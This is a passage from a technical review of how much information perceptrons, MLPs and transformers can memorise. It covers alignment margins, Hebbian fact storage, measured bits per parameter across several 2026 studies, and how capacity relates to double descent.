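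Under *vector alignment*, the cosine of the angle between output and target must be at least κ, so for κ > 0, output components perpendicular to the target make the condition harder to meet. The capacity is again 2d² patterns per position at κ = 0, but it falls to 2d when the permitted angle is 45 degrees. As the angle shrinks to zero, the capacity approaches d²/(d − ½), because exact alignment imposes d − 1 equations, which use up one weight each, and one inequality, which uses up half a weight. For d = 16, the three capacities are 512, 32 and 16.5. The two definitions agree for large d if κ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

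Bocchi and colleagues tested both formulas with sequences of 1,000 tokens and embeddings of up to four dimensions. As predicted, the standard-alignment results for different d fell on one curve when plotted against √d κ, while the vector-alignment results depended on d. Language models use embeddings with thousands of dimensions, so the tests cover only the low end of the range. The token perceptron also uses a fixed matrix at each position instead of attention. Its storage problem has no competing targets, so its capacity formula contains no logarithm.

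### Margins in fact-storing MLPs

In a transformer, attention supplies the key to the MLP, usually with some noise from other tokens. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore study the *decoding margin*, the smallest amount by which a right answer outscores a wrong one. They inserted a fixed MLP into a small transformer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and return the matching value. The MLP alone stored every fact as soon as its margin was positive, but the transformer recalled the facts reliably only when the margin was well above zero.

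To find out how the margin depends on the number of facts F, they constructed an MLP with m hidden units:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The matrices A and G contain random numbers, so each key produces m hidden values. B then links these values to the targets by the Hebbian rule. For random embeddings, with a constant C,

margin ≥ 1 − C√(F ln F/(md)).

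The 1 comes from the fact we are looking up, and the second term is interference from the other facts. If we ignore the slow growth of the logarithm, doubling the number of facts reduces a guaranteed margin of 0.5 to about 0.29, and quadrupling it reduces the margin to about zero. To keep the margin constant, the parameter count, which is proportional to md, must grow as F ln F. The linear memory's d² must grow at the same rate, and no network can do better if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits.

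Garcia and colleagues varied the number of facts and hidden units, and the measured margins closely followed the formula. But even an improved construction, which fits the matrices by least squares, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent, so the analysis shows how capacity grows but does not locate a sharp threshold. The margin shrinks further when embeddings crowd together, as they do in real language models.

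The decoding margin also can't be compared directly with κ, because the weights have no fixed length. The construction sets the scale by making each fact's own contribution about 1.

### Bits per parameter and patterns per parameter

Counting patterns can be misleading when the patterns carry different amounts of information. A perceptron's random label carries one bit, so its capacity of two patterns per weight at κ = 0 is also two bits per weight. A fact in the linear memory selects one of n targets, so it carries log₂ n bits, or about 15.5 bits when n is 46,500. As the memory grows, the number of facts per matrix entry at the threshold keeps falling, but the information stored per entry approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits.

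*How much do language models memorize?* measured this information in GPT-style transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, we can use the model to encode the sequence in −log₂ p bits, and the bits saved count as memorised. As the number of training sequences grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

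One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, as much information as 35,700 complete sequences. This is 3.65 bits per parameter, equivalent to a third of a token or 0.005 sequences. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Unlike the perceptron's capacity, this measure also counts partial success. A language model that raises the probability of the right token from 1/2,048 to 1/4 has stored 9 of the token's 11 bits, even if it ranks another token first. The plateau is therefore a limit on total storage, which can differ from the load at which a perfect fit becomes impossible.

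### Later measurements

Later experiments varied the data, the training and the definition of capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random 100-bit sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured very small transformers on random inputs and targets.

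| Source | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| *How much do language models memorize?* | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, training all weights | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger data sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter based on earlier work, but the last two results fall below it. Training time explains part of the spread. Tan and colleagues' model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The definition of capacity also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues credit a model with all 100 bits of a sequence once it predicts 90 per cent of them correctly, but give no credit for partial knowledge of other sequences. They also showed the model some sequences far more often than others during training,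 so it had less chance to learn the rare ones.

The test by Basareh and colleagues comes closest to the perceptron's definition of capacity, because it requires every answer to be right. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of facts in up to 40,000 passes through the data. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, 19 dimensions were enough. The transformer layer then had only 4,617 parameters, while the embedding table had about 316,000. Counting all of them gives 2.2 bits per parameter, but counting the layer alone would give about 150. The embeddings were trained, unlike those in the linear memory, which are fixed and random. The required width also grew much faster with the number of facts when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so the result still depends on how the network is trained.

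Two of these experiments support the focus on MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on a second set of sequences until it forgot the first. Restoring only the old MLP weights brought accuracy on the first set back above chance. Tan and colleagues froze a model and trained small additions to its weights, called LoRA adapters. Adapters on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.03 for adapters of nearly the same size on the attention layers.

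In another of their tests, an adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scores were too small to express confident predictions. Training one additional number, which multiplied all the scores, raised this to 3.23 bits. The multiplier by itself changes the model's confidence but not which token ranks first.

### When the data exceed the capacity

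Measuring capacity in bits also lets us predict where double descent occurs as the amount of data grows. For ordinary text, *How much do language models memorize?* estimated a data set's information content from how well a reference model could compress it, and compared this with the trained model's capacity. Performance on new text worsened as the information content approached capacity and improved rapidly once it exceeded capacity. The paper suggests that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. Test loss on random sequences peaked at the same point. These sequences contain no rule to learn, so the improvement after the peak can only mean that the model stops making confident wrong predictions about new sequences.

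Large language models train on far more data than they could memorise. The paper's example is a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of its training data. This capacity estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but even if the text could be compressed tenfold, it would be almost 200 times larger than the estimate.
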